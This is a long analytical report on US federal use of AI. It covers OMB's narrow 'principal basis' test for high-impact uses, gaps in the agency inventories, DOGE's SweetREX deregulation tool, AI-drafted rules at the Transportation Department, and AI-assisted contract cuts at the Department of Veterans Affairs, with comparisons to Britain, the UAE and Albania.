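Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores each application for signs of fraud. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed uses. An officer looks at the score, reads the file and decides whether to stop the payment. The office can argue that her reading is the principal basis for the decision and that she uses the score only to see where to look harder. If the office documents this conclusion, M-25-21 no longer requires it to test the tool, assess its impact or offer a way to appeal.

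Whether the office is right depends on how the officer uses the score. Suppose she has four minutes for each file and stops payment to 97 of every 100 applicants with a high score, but almost nobody with a low one. The score then determines the outcome of most cases, regardless of the written procedure. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this more likely when staff are busy. M-25-21 does not require agencies to measure how often officials depart from a tool's advice, so the office can classify the software without knowing how often the officer does so.

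The definition is even harder to apply to software that sorts cases for human attention. If a tool ranks 10,000 tips about crime and investigators have time for only the top 500, people make every decision to investigate, but the ranking may be the only reason nobody acted on the other 9,500. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB lists AI that "merely informs" a decision and AI that "silently declines to take an action" among the situations in which risks arise. But that list doesn't change the definition that triggers the safeguards.

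Under the Biden administration's rules, the test was whether AI could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The fraud score would probably have met it. OMB's 2025 reporting instructions still use nearly the same words to decide whether a research project belongs in the inventory. A research tool that significantly influences decisions about individuals must appear in the inventory, but it can still go without the high-impact label.

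One argument for the narrower test is that officials read many things that influence them, so a broad test might require even a search tool that finds old rulings to have its own impact assessment and appeals process. An agency with a few specialists would have to spread them over hundreds of minor tools. M-25-21 also rules out the simplest way to evade the test, because a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

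Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because such systems usually work with people. She finds it much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process at all. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called OMB's definition "extremely narrow". A narrow definition would be easier to defend if agencies had to publish how often their staff overrule each tool they exempt.

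Agencies also read the phrase in different ways. OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have more than one, but Brookings describes the criterion as "the principal basis". At Homeland Security, according to Brookings, Immigration and Customs Enforcement exempted uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled its uses high-impact even though it noted that their output was not the sole basis. The same kind of advisory tool could therefore be subject to safeguards in one part of a department but not in another.

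### What the agencies' own figures reveal

Agencies labelled 445 of their AI uses, or 12.3 per cent, high-impact. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of them, Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55. Health and Human Services reported two, although Brookings counts 89 of its uses as supporting health and medical services. Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap this large also suggests that the two departments apply the label differently.

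The share of risky uses appears to have fallen. For 2024, Brookings counts 351 uses that affected rights or safety under the Biden administration's definition, or 16.5 per cent. Part of the fall is due to NASA, which added hundreds of research entries but only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent. There is hardly any change if the comparison starts from OMB's first count for 2024, which was 227 risky uses, or 13 per cent.

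Following the same uses from one year to the next is more informative. Brookings matched more than 1,000 by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded tools included machine-learning systems that sort threats at FBI field offices and support investigations. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

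Agencies kept the label on about 85 per cent of the matched risky uses. But four times as many uses lost the label as gained it, and the usual reason for losing it was "principal basis". The matching covers only 207 of the 351 uses from 2024. Agencies may have retired or renamed the other 144, but outsiders can't easily check because the uses lack stable identification numbers.

A further 110 uses fall into a new class that OMB's file calls presumed high-impact but not high-impact. OMB's list presumed these uses were high-impact, but agencies exempted them, at a rate of about one for every four uses they labeled high-impact. NASA's spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had first identified three potentially high-impact uses and dropped them after a "thorough assessment". Some of these exemptions must be correct, since OMB's categories are broad and it expected exceptions. Agencies' explanations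 often rely on the phrase "principal basis", which an outsider can't check without knowing how staff use the tool.

### Missing safeguards and the April deadline

Agencies must answer detailed questions about safeguards once a high-impact use is fully in operation. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of these uses lacked at least some of the required information. It counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as still in progress.

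AI Analytics found no answer about testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, or about 71 per cent. But it counted every use labelled high-impact, including those still in development or in pilots, whose owners don't have to answer yet. It is fairer to compare only the uses with answers. Of the 127 uses with answers about testing before deployment, agencies reported completed tests for 45 and tests in progress for 82. On appeals, they reported an established process for 16 uses and one in progress for 78, and marked 34 as not applicable.

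An agency may have done the work even if its answer is blank or unfinished. Agencies began posting their inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline, so an existing tool could lawfully have had unfinished safeguards when its agency posted. OMB had last updated its combined file on 14 April when Government Executive wrote about it, and some agencies may have added details on their own websites later. Still, OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the deadline, and its file was still mostly blank 11 days after the deadline.

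The government had reported much better results a year earlier. According to *AI in Action*, a summary by the federal Chief Information Officers Council, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of their rights- or safety-impacting uses by 16 December 2024. In the 2025 file, 37 high-impact uses have a completed assessment, or 29 per cent of those with an answer. The definitions and questions had changed, and agencies reported both sets of figures themselves, so the comparison can't prove that safeguards got worse. But the public now has less evidence that safeguards exist. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs, for example, had published more detail about its risk management in 2024.

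FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, adding details and in some cases removing the high-impact label. OMB had told agencies to bring high-impact tools without the required safeguards into compliance or stop using them, but a tool that lost the label could keep running without the safeguards. An agency may have removed a label for that reason, or because a closer look showed that the label was wrong. The timing alone doesn't show which, but it gives independent readers good reason to examine those uses first.

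### Innocent explanations

Confusion accounts for some of the inconsistency. Federal employees told Brookings that offices were unsure what to report and in how much detail. Some listed statistical programming languages as AI uses, occasionally several times, while others left them out. Two Justice offices gave different risk labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The department was probably not trying to hide the tool, since one of the entries labels it high-impact.

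OMB contributed to the confusion. In M-25-21, it tells agencies to base their final decision on the definition in Section 6, but the definition is in Section 5. It also replaced the Biden administration's criteria while agencies were still learning them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has found that the layers of AI guidance and purchasing rules can be hard to navigate. Agencies and suppliers particularly struggle to tell when in a purchase to assess the risks.

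Agencies were also short of time and staff. A 43-day government shutdown delayed the 2025 inventories, and the government has few AI specialists. Brookings found that the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Many recently hired specialists were still on probation when the administration began cutting staff, which made them easier to dismiss.

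These explanations probably cover much of the missing paperwork. They are less convincing for the labels, because confusion alone should produce errors in both directions, and the matched uses moved mostly towards fewer safeguards. The change of definition could explain that pattern without bad faith, since OMB replaced a broad test with a narrower one. In that case the agencies applied the rule correctly, and the problem is the rule itself, which OMB wrote while it was also responsible for speeding up the use of AI.

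Analysts could compare two years of inventories, find the 32 downgraded uses and count the blanks only because Congress and OMB require agencies to publish inventories of their own AI use. But someone would need access to the tools and the case files to establish whether a blank means a missing safeguard.

### Britain's transparency records

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body writes a record for each relevant tool. The record has a short account in plain language and a longer technical one that covers subjects such as the tool's data, its risks and the role of staff. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law.

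Its test is broader than OMB's. A department must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public, or that the public deals with directly. The imaginary fraud score would need a record even if an officer always made the final decision, and so would a chatbot that only answers taxpayers' questions.

Departments published few records at first, with only 33 out by January 2025, according to *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. The committee warned that slow progress on transparency put public trust at risk. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, had surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of eligible tools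 had a record, because some of the surveyed tools would not have needed one and other departments had adopted more tools since.

American agencies publish thousands of short entries, but safeguards apply only to the uses that meet a narrow definition. British departments work under a wider definition, but they published few records in the first year. The US model gives outsiders a better idea of how widely government uses AI, while a completed British record explains more about how a single tool affects a decision. A government could combine the two by listing every tool briefly and publishing a full record for any that significantly influences a decision.

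### Lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates and procurement in Albania

Some governments have announced plans to use AI in more central functions of the state. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. The Financial Times reported that the government planned to have AI help write new laws and review and amend existing ones. The office would link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, so that the AI could regularly suggest changes. The government expected to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent.

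That figure is a target for speed. It doesn't indicate how many of the AI's suggestions officials would reject or whether a citizen could learn which parts of a law came from software. Only half the members of the country's Federal National Council are elected, and the council mainly advises on legislation, so voters have fewer ways to contest the results than in a parliamentary democracy. Still, people may benefit from a system that finds contradictory or outdated laws, if human lawyers check its proposals.

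In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption, a serious problem in Albania. A fair automated process could strengthen citizens' influence if it stopped officials from selling contracts to their friends.

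The title exaggerated the legal change. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person remained formally accountable. The practical change was harder to judge. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight and had not addressed the risk of someone manipulating the system. To check Rama's promise, Albanians would need to know which tenders Diella assessed, what instructions it followed and how often an official overruled it.

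## How did US agencies use AI to review and draft regulations?

In 2025 DOGE developed a program that reads federal regulations, recommends which to delete and drafts the paperwork for repealing them. That summer DOGE presented it as a tool for "regulation extermination" to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose rules cover subjects such as sex discrimination in mortgage assistance and legal aid in foreclosure cases. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the program's name, SweetREX, comes from the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, who was a third-year economics student.

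Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group critical of the administration, obtained the presentation and the instructions for staff under the Freedom of Information Act. The released file, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, is good evidence of how DOGE meant the program to work but weaker evidence of how well it worked, because much of the file is a sales pitch.

### The plan to repeal half of federal rules

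DOGE wanted to use the tool across the whole government. The Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025 that proposed analysing about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminating about 100,000 of them by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of the president's inauguration. The tool would do most of this "with some staff feedback", according to the extract from the Post's report on Public Citizen's *WaPo* page. Agencies had until 1 September to compile their own lists of rules to delete, which DOGE would then combine, according to Thubron, in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

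The leaked presentation reported by the Post called the program the DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool. The program is very probably SweetREX, because HUD's guide uses almost the same name and its slides repeat phrases from the leaked presentation.

DOGE said that complying with federal rules cost $3.1 trillion a year and that repealing half of them would save $1.5 trillion. The saving is about half the cost, so DOGE seems to have assumed that the deleted rules cost as much as the average rule. The compliance figure also leaves out the benefits of the rules. White House spokesman Harrison Fields said that the work was at an early stage and that the White House had not approved any single plan.

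### What the program reads and what it looks for

SweetREX goes through the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, one short numbered section at a time. For each section, it finds the statutes that the online code cites as the section's legal authority and downloads their text from a House of Representatives website. It also adds the statutes for the larger part of the code that contains the section. A large language model, mainly Google's Gemini, then compares the section with the statutes.

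The program first checks whether a statute requires the section. If it finds no such requirement, it recommends deleting the section. If it finds one, staff consider whether they can cut individual clauses.

A rule can be lawful even if no statute requires it. Congress often lets an agency make rules on a subject without requiring any particular one, and for those rules the correct answer to the program's question, whether a statute requires the rule, is no. An agency may repeal them, but the lack of a requirement isn't itself a reason to do so.

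DOGE also gave the program nine criteria for judging whether a rule met the administration's standards. DOGE said it had derived them from an executive order and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The right-hand column below lists what a careful reviewer would need to apply each criterion.

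| The program flags a rule if it... | Material a reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| 1. lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute | The statute and court rulings on it |
| 2. raises serious constitutional concerns or may exceed federal power | Constitutional case law |
| 3. rests on an unlawful delegation of Congress's power to make law | The statute and case law |
| 4. addresses a major social, political or economic issue without clear authorisation | The statute, case law and a view of which issues are major |
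| 5. imposes significant costs on private parties that appear to outweigh public benefits | Evidence on costs and benefits |
| 6. harms the national interest by unjustifiably impeding innovation or development | Economic evidence and a view of the national interest |
| 7. places undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprise | Evidence on costs and a view of which burdens are undue |
| 8. repeats the statute without adding useful detail | The rule and the statute |
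| 9. explicitly classifies people by race or treats them differently by race, whatever the intent | The rule, and case law on when the government may do this |

Criteria 5 to 7 are policy judgments, and DOGE described each as a "high-level" matter of policy. They reflect the president's order rather than *Loper Bright*, which concerned the interpretation of statutes, not the cost of rules. An elected president may reasonably want agencies to repeal expensive rules, and staff applying the order by hand would have faced the same questions.

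However, the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory text. Statutes rarely include figures for what a rule costs a landlord or how many injuries it prevents, so the model had to judge costs and benefits from the rule's wording and what it had learned in training. DOGE told staff that the documents would include a "basic" economic impact, with a more complex analysis to follow in about a month.

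The legal criteria are also difficult to apply from statutes alone. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that *Loper Bright* gives only a vague description of the ways Congress can leave decisions to agencies, and that a language model could not make reasoned judgments about them.

Outsiders still can't tell how strictly the model applied the criteria, because HUD withheld the pages on the prompt and on a "high threshold for compliance". DOGE said the prompt was more than 8,000 words long. HUD claimed an exemption that protects internal deliberation, and it has withheld over 100 documents about the project, according to Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

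### From a spreadsheet to a final rule

The program puts its findings in a spreadsheet with one row for each section. The released documents describe the following steps:

1. Staff who run the relevant programme review each row, agree or disagree with the verdict and may add clauses to delete or restore.
2. They recommend a legal procedure for the change, and government lawyers review their choices.
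3. The lawyers upload the spreadsheet. The program returns a marked-up version of the regulation and drafts of the documents that announce the change.
4. The lawyers edit the drafts and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews important rules before agencies publish them.
5. After the public has commented, the program groups the comments by argument and drafts responses. Staff choose which arguments to use.
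6. The program emails a draft of the final rule within a few minutes, and staff edit and submit it.

DOGE presented this as four applications. It scheduled the comment-analysis application for early August 2025 and the one that writes final rules for September, so part of what it was offering HUD was not yet finished.

The choice of procedure in step 2 determines when the public can comment. Under the normal notice-and-comment procedure, people can respond before the agency decides. A direct final rule skips the proposal and takes effect unless significant objections arrive. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards. DOGE's guide told staff to use the normal procedure for controversial or important deletions and direct final rules for routine ones. But the program drafts both a proposal and a direct final rule every time, because the second takes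 almost no extra work. If lawyers are short of time, they already have a draft of the version with less public involvement.

Agencies were also trying quicker procedures that did not involve AI. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy* lists 13 direct final rules that the Energy Department issued in May 2025 on a novel legal theory. In an October memo, OIRA's acting head told agencies to withdraw "facially unlawful" rules quickly and set much shorter deadlines for OIRA's reviews. Susan Dudley, who led OIRA under President George W. Bush, criticised the memo in The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025). She argued that shortcuts around public engagement and analysis can produce worse regulation even if the goal is to deregulate. OIRA is part of OMB, which has to speed up agencies' use of AI and also reviews the rules they draft with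 it.

Sorting comments is probably the most useful part of the program and also one of the hardest to check. Agencies under earlier administrations used AI to categorise comments because a controversial rule can attract hundreds of thousands, many of them nearly identical. The software can give an engineer more influence by finding their letter among 50,000 copies of a form letter, or take that influence away by merging the letter into a group labelled "safety concerns". DOGE told staff that they would select the arguments they believed should be in the final rule, but the law requires an agency to answer every significant comment.

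### How the form favours deletion

DOGE assured HUD's staff that they were in control of every decision, and the spreadsheet let them reverse any verdict. But DOGE also told them that the proposed eliminations were "the default case". Staff who wanted to keep a section that the program recommended deleting had to write about three to four sentences, ideally explaining why the section was essential to the agency's mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of a programme. They had to write about one sentence to delete a section that the program recommended keeping, and nothing to agree with it.

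Each section requires little writing, but the total adds up over several hundred. Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 400 sections marked for deletion, and half of them deserve to stay. Reading a section, the statute and the program's explanation takes half an hour, and defending a section takes another 15 minutes.

- The team needs 250 hours to do the whole job, so in 100 hours it gets through 160 sections. It saves 80 of them and agrees to delete the other 80.
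- That leaves 240 sections that nobody has examined. Keeping all of them would take 720 to 960 sentences of reasons, which the team couldn't honestly write without reading the sections.
- If the team accepts the default for those 240, about 120 rules that deserved to stay go forward for repeal.

If unexamined rules stayed in force and the team did the same work, none of those 120 would go forward, but about 120 rules that deserved repeal would survive. The choice of default therefore determines the outcome of 240 cases in this example, more than the team's review does. Later reviewers might catch some of the mistakes, but they would have the same rules to get through.

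The form also affects the reasons the government gives in public. DOGE told reviewers that the program would use their explanations to draft the proposed rule. If a reviewer agrees with the program's verdict and writes nothing, the draft has to rely on the program's own explanation. A published notice could then justify a repeal with reasons that no official had worked out, though a lawyer might have edited them. Staff who agreed with a verdict for a different reason could give that reason, but that meant more writing.

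Supporters of deregulation could reply that the usual process favours existing rules just as strongly. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must do legal research, write a proposal and defend it in court, while an outdated rule stays in force by default. Reversing the default makes officials look at rules they would otherwise ignore. This is a fair argument for requiring a review, and some of the guide's targets, such as rules for defunct programmes, are easy to justify. But it doesn't explain why keeping a rule should take three or four times as much writing as deleting one, since requiring two sentences either way would still force the review.

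Staff could also struggle to find an option between keeping text and deleting it. Under the guide, they could make small wording changes but were to ask for a substantive rewrite only "as a last resort". An official who thought a rule had a sound purpose but a clumsy method would have found it easier to delete the method than to improve it.

### Checking the claimed time savings

DOGE claims in one slide that the program increases output about 15 times and saves 93 per cent of the hours spent on each section. In the file HUD released, the slide's text lists a total of 30 hours without the program and 1.2 hours with it, a saving of 96 per cent. FedScoop instead reports 36 hours and 2.4 hours, which match both of DOGE's claims.

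The rest of the evidence also supports 36 hours. According to The Western Journal, the July presentation put the human work for the whole project at 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours for each of 100,000 rules. The legible figures in HUD's slide cover drafting the proposal, answering comments and drafting the final rule. The column for the slide's first task, researching the statute and choosing what to keep, was garbled in the extracted text. It presumably accounts for the missing time, which would be 6 hours without the program and 1.2 with it.

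The slide's totals cover all four tasks, though FedScoop applies them to reviewing public comments alone. DOGE claimed a reduction in the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments from 10 hours to 12 minutes. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) similarly reports that the tool could process that many in less than half an hour.

Neither 10 hours nor 12 minutes is enough time for a person to read 100,000 comments. Staff would have to read almost three a second to finish in 10 hours. The former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly. If the program's summaries are reliable, it may therefore save more time than DOGE claimed. But 12 minutes leaves no time for anyone to check the summaries.

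Even at DOGE's speed of 2.4 hours per section, the plan's 100,000 sections would have taken 240,000 hours, the full-time work of 300 people between the September deadline and 20 January. Lawyers would have had to do much of this work, and HUD's Office of General Counsel had lost 39 per cent of its staff by June 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026).

### What agencies did with the program

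DOGE reported in July 2025 that HUD had used the program to make decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. Three HUD employees told The Washington Post that staff had recently used an AI tool to review hundreds, and perhaps more than 1,000, lines of regulation. The 1,083 decisions did not themselves repeal any regulations, although some news reports described them as repeals. HUD still has to publish the changes, and Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* notes that repeals would go through proposed rules, OIRA review and public comment.

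Emails at HUD help date the work. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes a thread from late May and early June 2025 about "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets", with instructions attached. The group inferred that AI had produced the spreadsheets. The same instructions appear in the SweetREX file, which makes the inference much stronger.

The only direct report on the tool's accuracy comes from a HUD employee, who told the Post that it had made several errors. According to the employee, the tool's output described the people who drafted certain rules as misunderstanding the law, when the tool had misread the language. Nobody has published an error rate, so it's impossible to tell whether such errors were rare or common across the 1,083 sections.

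DOGE also claimed that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lending to consumers, had used the tool to write "100% of deregulations". That figure comes from DOGE's own presentation and doesn't show how many rules were involved. Democracy Forward has obtained records in which the Department of Veterans Affairs confirms using AI to repeal guidance documents, which explain how an agency applies its rules. Agencies can usually withdraw guidance without asking for public comment, so fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

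It is unclear how close agencies came to the target of 100,000 repeals. A person familiar with the records request told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, would show whether HUD had repealed anything because of SweetREX. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* measures regulatory and deregulatory actions by their cost, so it can't show which repeals began as a model's recommendation. HUD didn't answer when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed SweetREX.

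HUD's AI use case inventory omits SweetREX. HUD may have thought the tool belonged to DOGE, or may never have formally adopted it. Agencies can list such tools, as the Treasury Department did with one that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the rescission documents. Even if HUD had listed SweetREX, it could have avoided classifying it as high-impact by arguing that staff judgment was the principal basis for each repeal.

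### Drafting new rules at the Department of Transportation

The Department of Transportation also planned to use AI to draft new rules. Its rules cover areas such as aircraft and gas pipeline safety. ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees, that more than 100 staff had attended a demonstration of Gemini the month before. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations.

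The presenter asked the audience for a topic and gave Gemini some keywords. Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it had an explanation but not the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Three people present said the presenter showed little concern about invented facts, which he expected staff to correct. Three attendees believed he was the department's acting chief AI officer, whose job includes overseeing AI safeguards.

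In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting, adding that the department was "flooding the zone".

Staff would have 30 days to collect the evidence, consult specialists, settle the policy and check a draft that took 20 minutes to produce. Complex rules normally take months or years. The department had meanwhile lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

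Officials disagreed about how serious the plan was. Zerzan called the department "the point of the spear" and said the president was very excited. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies, and two of them doubted the department's claim to be leading one. One called it "very much a marketing thing". Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department, took the plan seriously enough to warn that people would get hurt, and compared Gemini to a high school intern writing the rules.

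An employee whom the department had briefed said it had already gone beyond the demonstration and used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished in January. In February, Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, responded to the report in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The article urged advocates to search the department's new rules for errors and to press it, in comments and in court, to disclose where it had used AI. Without disclosure, readers can recognise a badly reasoned rule but can't tell whether a model or a person wrote it.

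### The legal duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to explain their rules, and a repeal counts as a rule. Courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency fails this test if it:

- relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider;
- ignores an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it; or
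- gives one so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

The Supreme Court set out this test in 1983, when it rejected the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. Deregulation therefore has to meet the same standard as regulation. DOGE told agencies that the program's "evidence-backed flags" would protect them in court. A flag would help if it led a lawyer to a real conflict between a rule and a statute, but it would do little to defend a repeal based on cost if nobody had collected evidence of the cost.

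Legal mistakes would also be hard to defend. Since *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading, whether a lawyer or a model produced it. If HUD repealed a rule because it believed the statute gave it no authority, and a judge disagreed, the repeal would lose its stated justification.

It is less clear whether an agency breaks the law by approving a sound draft without thinking about it. Ascher argues that agencies have a duty to consider the relevant factors, respond to comments and keep an open mind, and that officials can't meet these duties by proofreading a model's output. He calls the arguments reasonable but untested. Earlier cases support him, since courts insisted that responsibility for a policy decision stays with the agency "rather than the computer". But courts are reluctant to examine what officials were thinking and usually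 judge the explanation in the record, so a well-argued notice might survive even if the official who signed it had only skimmed it.

James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA* that an agency can't know whether a commercial model relied on an improper factor, such as a prejudice absorbed from its training data. The government mostly buys AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which limit its power to demand training data or audit logs. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use the slower procedure for negotiated contracts when AI will support decisions like these.

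Better contracts would help auditors, but a list of training data wouldn't show why a model flagged a particular housing rule. An agency could learn more by changing one thing at a time, for example by running the same sections through the program with neutral instructions and counting how many deletions disappeared. HUD could do this without the supplier's permission. The comparison would also test a concern FedScoop's source raised, that a model tends to give its users the answer they want.

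### When people can check a draft

In a second essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) compares a language model to a junior employee who works hard, writes well and makes mistakes with complete confidence. He thinks agencies could use language models to summarise research, argue against their own proposals, improve prose and perhaps sort comments, as long as a manager properly reviews the work each time.

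Automation bias makes that review harder. Reviewers know to be careful with a clumsy draft from a junior lawyer, but a model's draft reads smoothly whether or not its facts are right. Staff who stop writing may also lose practice at working through the problem. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Dooling told ProPublica that agencies should still try the tools, with a lot of scepticism.

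Ascher's most useful rule is that agencies shouldn't use a model's output if checking it takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but not whether it is consistent with all of them. Similarly, if SweetREX finds that a statute requires a rule, it can cite the provision, and a lawyer can confirm it in minutes. A finding that no statute requires the rule, which can lead to its deletion, is harder to check because the lawyer has to rule out every provision that might require it, including any that the code doesn't cite and the program therefore never read.

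He also wants agencies to generate only as much text as their staff can review, with more senior review where a mistake could cause harm. To test how well a model summarizes comments, he suggests running it on an old rulemaking and comparing its summary with the one the agency wrote at the time. If agencies can't verify the summaries, he thinks they may have to do without them, because a court can strike down a rule that leaves significant comments unanswered. He says that, under these principles, proposals to automate most of a rulemaking deserve "extreme skepticism".

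Defenders of the tools are more concerned about the harm of doing nothing. Avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa* reports that James Burnham, formerly DOGE's top lawyer, called the creative use of AI a logical way to advance the president's agenda in the limited time available. *What If We Could Use AI To Repeal Half of Government Regulations?*, on the blog From Poverty to Progress, argues that even politicians who favour deregulation achieve little because of the legal research and paperwork involved. It cites estimates that federal rules cost $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year. These estimates leave out the rules' benefits, and they come from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, and the National Association of Manufacturers, whose members have to comply with it. The point about paperwork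 holds even if the true figure is much lower.

The blog proposes repealing about 1 per cent of regulations each month, starting with those whose repeal would bring the greatest economic benefit. By DOGE's count, that is about 2,000 sections a month across the whole government, compared with 100,000 in a little over six months. Agencies might be able to meet Ascher's conditions at the slower pace if they had enough lawyers. They could give a written reason for every deletion, and economists could estimate the effects before anyone decided.

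## How was AI tied to cuts in the US federal workforce?

Agencies were short of people to check AI's work partly because the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce. In November 2025 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wrote that about 317,000 employees had left that year and that the government had hired roughly 68,000, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*

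Reporters and officials have said that the government used AI to choose what or whom to cut, that it intended AI to replace the people who left, and that agencies adopted AI because they had lost staff. There is good evidence for parts of this, but some of it was only planned.

### How many people left

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counts nearly 378,000 departures and 127,000 hires at 22 large agencies in 2025. These figures are higher than Kupor's partly because GAO includes temporary employees and people who moved between agencies. Staffing at the 22 agencies fell by about 256,000, or 11 per cent.

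| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development | 8,090 | 5,625 | −30.5% |
| Treasury, which includes the tax agency | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
| Health and Human Services | 93,035 | 74,795 | −19.6% |
| Agriculture | 91,047 | 74,956 | −17.7% |
| Transportation | 57,462 | 53,107 | −7.6% |
| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% |

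The Transportation Department's loss was smaller than average.

The total has changed little since then. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, with data as of September 2026, shows a net loss of 258,108 employees since 20 January 2025, leaving about 2.02 million, though some of the Pentagon's data were incomplete. Agencies have refilled few of the jobs. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis that found agencies had replaced 20,600 of the people who took the administration's main resignation offer. OPM disputed the findings and said that about 85 per cent of those who took the offer had not been replaced.

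That offer, the deferred resignation programme, let employees stop work and keep their pay for some months before they left. GAO found that about 129,000 people left this way in 2025. It also found that 83 per cent of all departures were retirements or resignations, while formal layoffs made up about 2 per cent. Some who resigned may have expected to lose their jobs anyway, so the official categories probably overstate how freely people left.

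### Did AI choose what to cut?

AI helped choose which spending to cut. DOGE used ChatGPT on the humanities grants and also used AI to sort contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work for DOGE at VA on 17 March 2025 and wrote the tool the next day. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, which Lavingia thought was impossible to do by hand. His program gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, with instructions to mark as "munchable" anything that did not directly support patient care. The instructions didn't cover how VA works or which contracts the law requires.

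The model wrongly valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica also found that it had marked an internet service contract as one VA could cancel. Lavingia acknowledged errors and said VA staff later corrected them. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia and the VA said that people reviewed contracts before cancelling them, but many employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decision. Even before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their defence to 255 characters.

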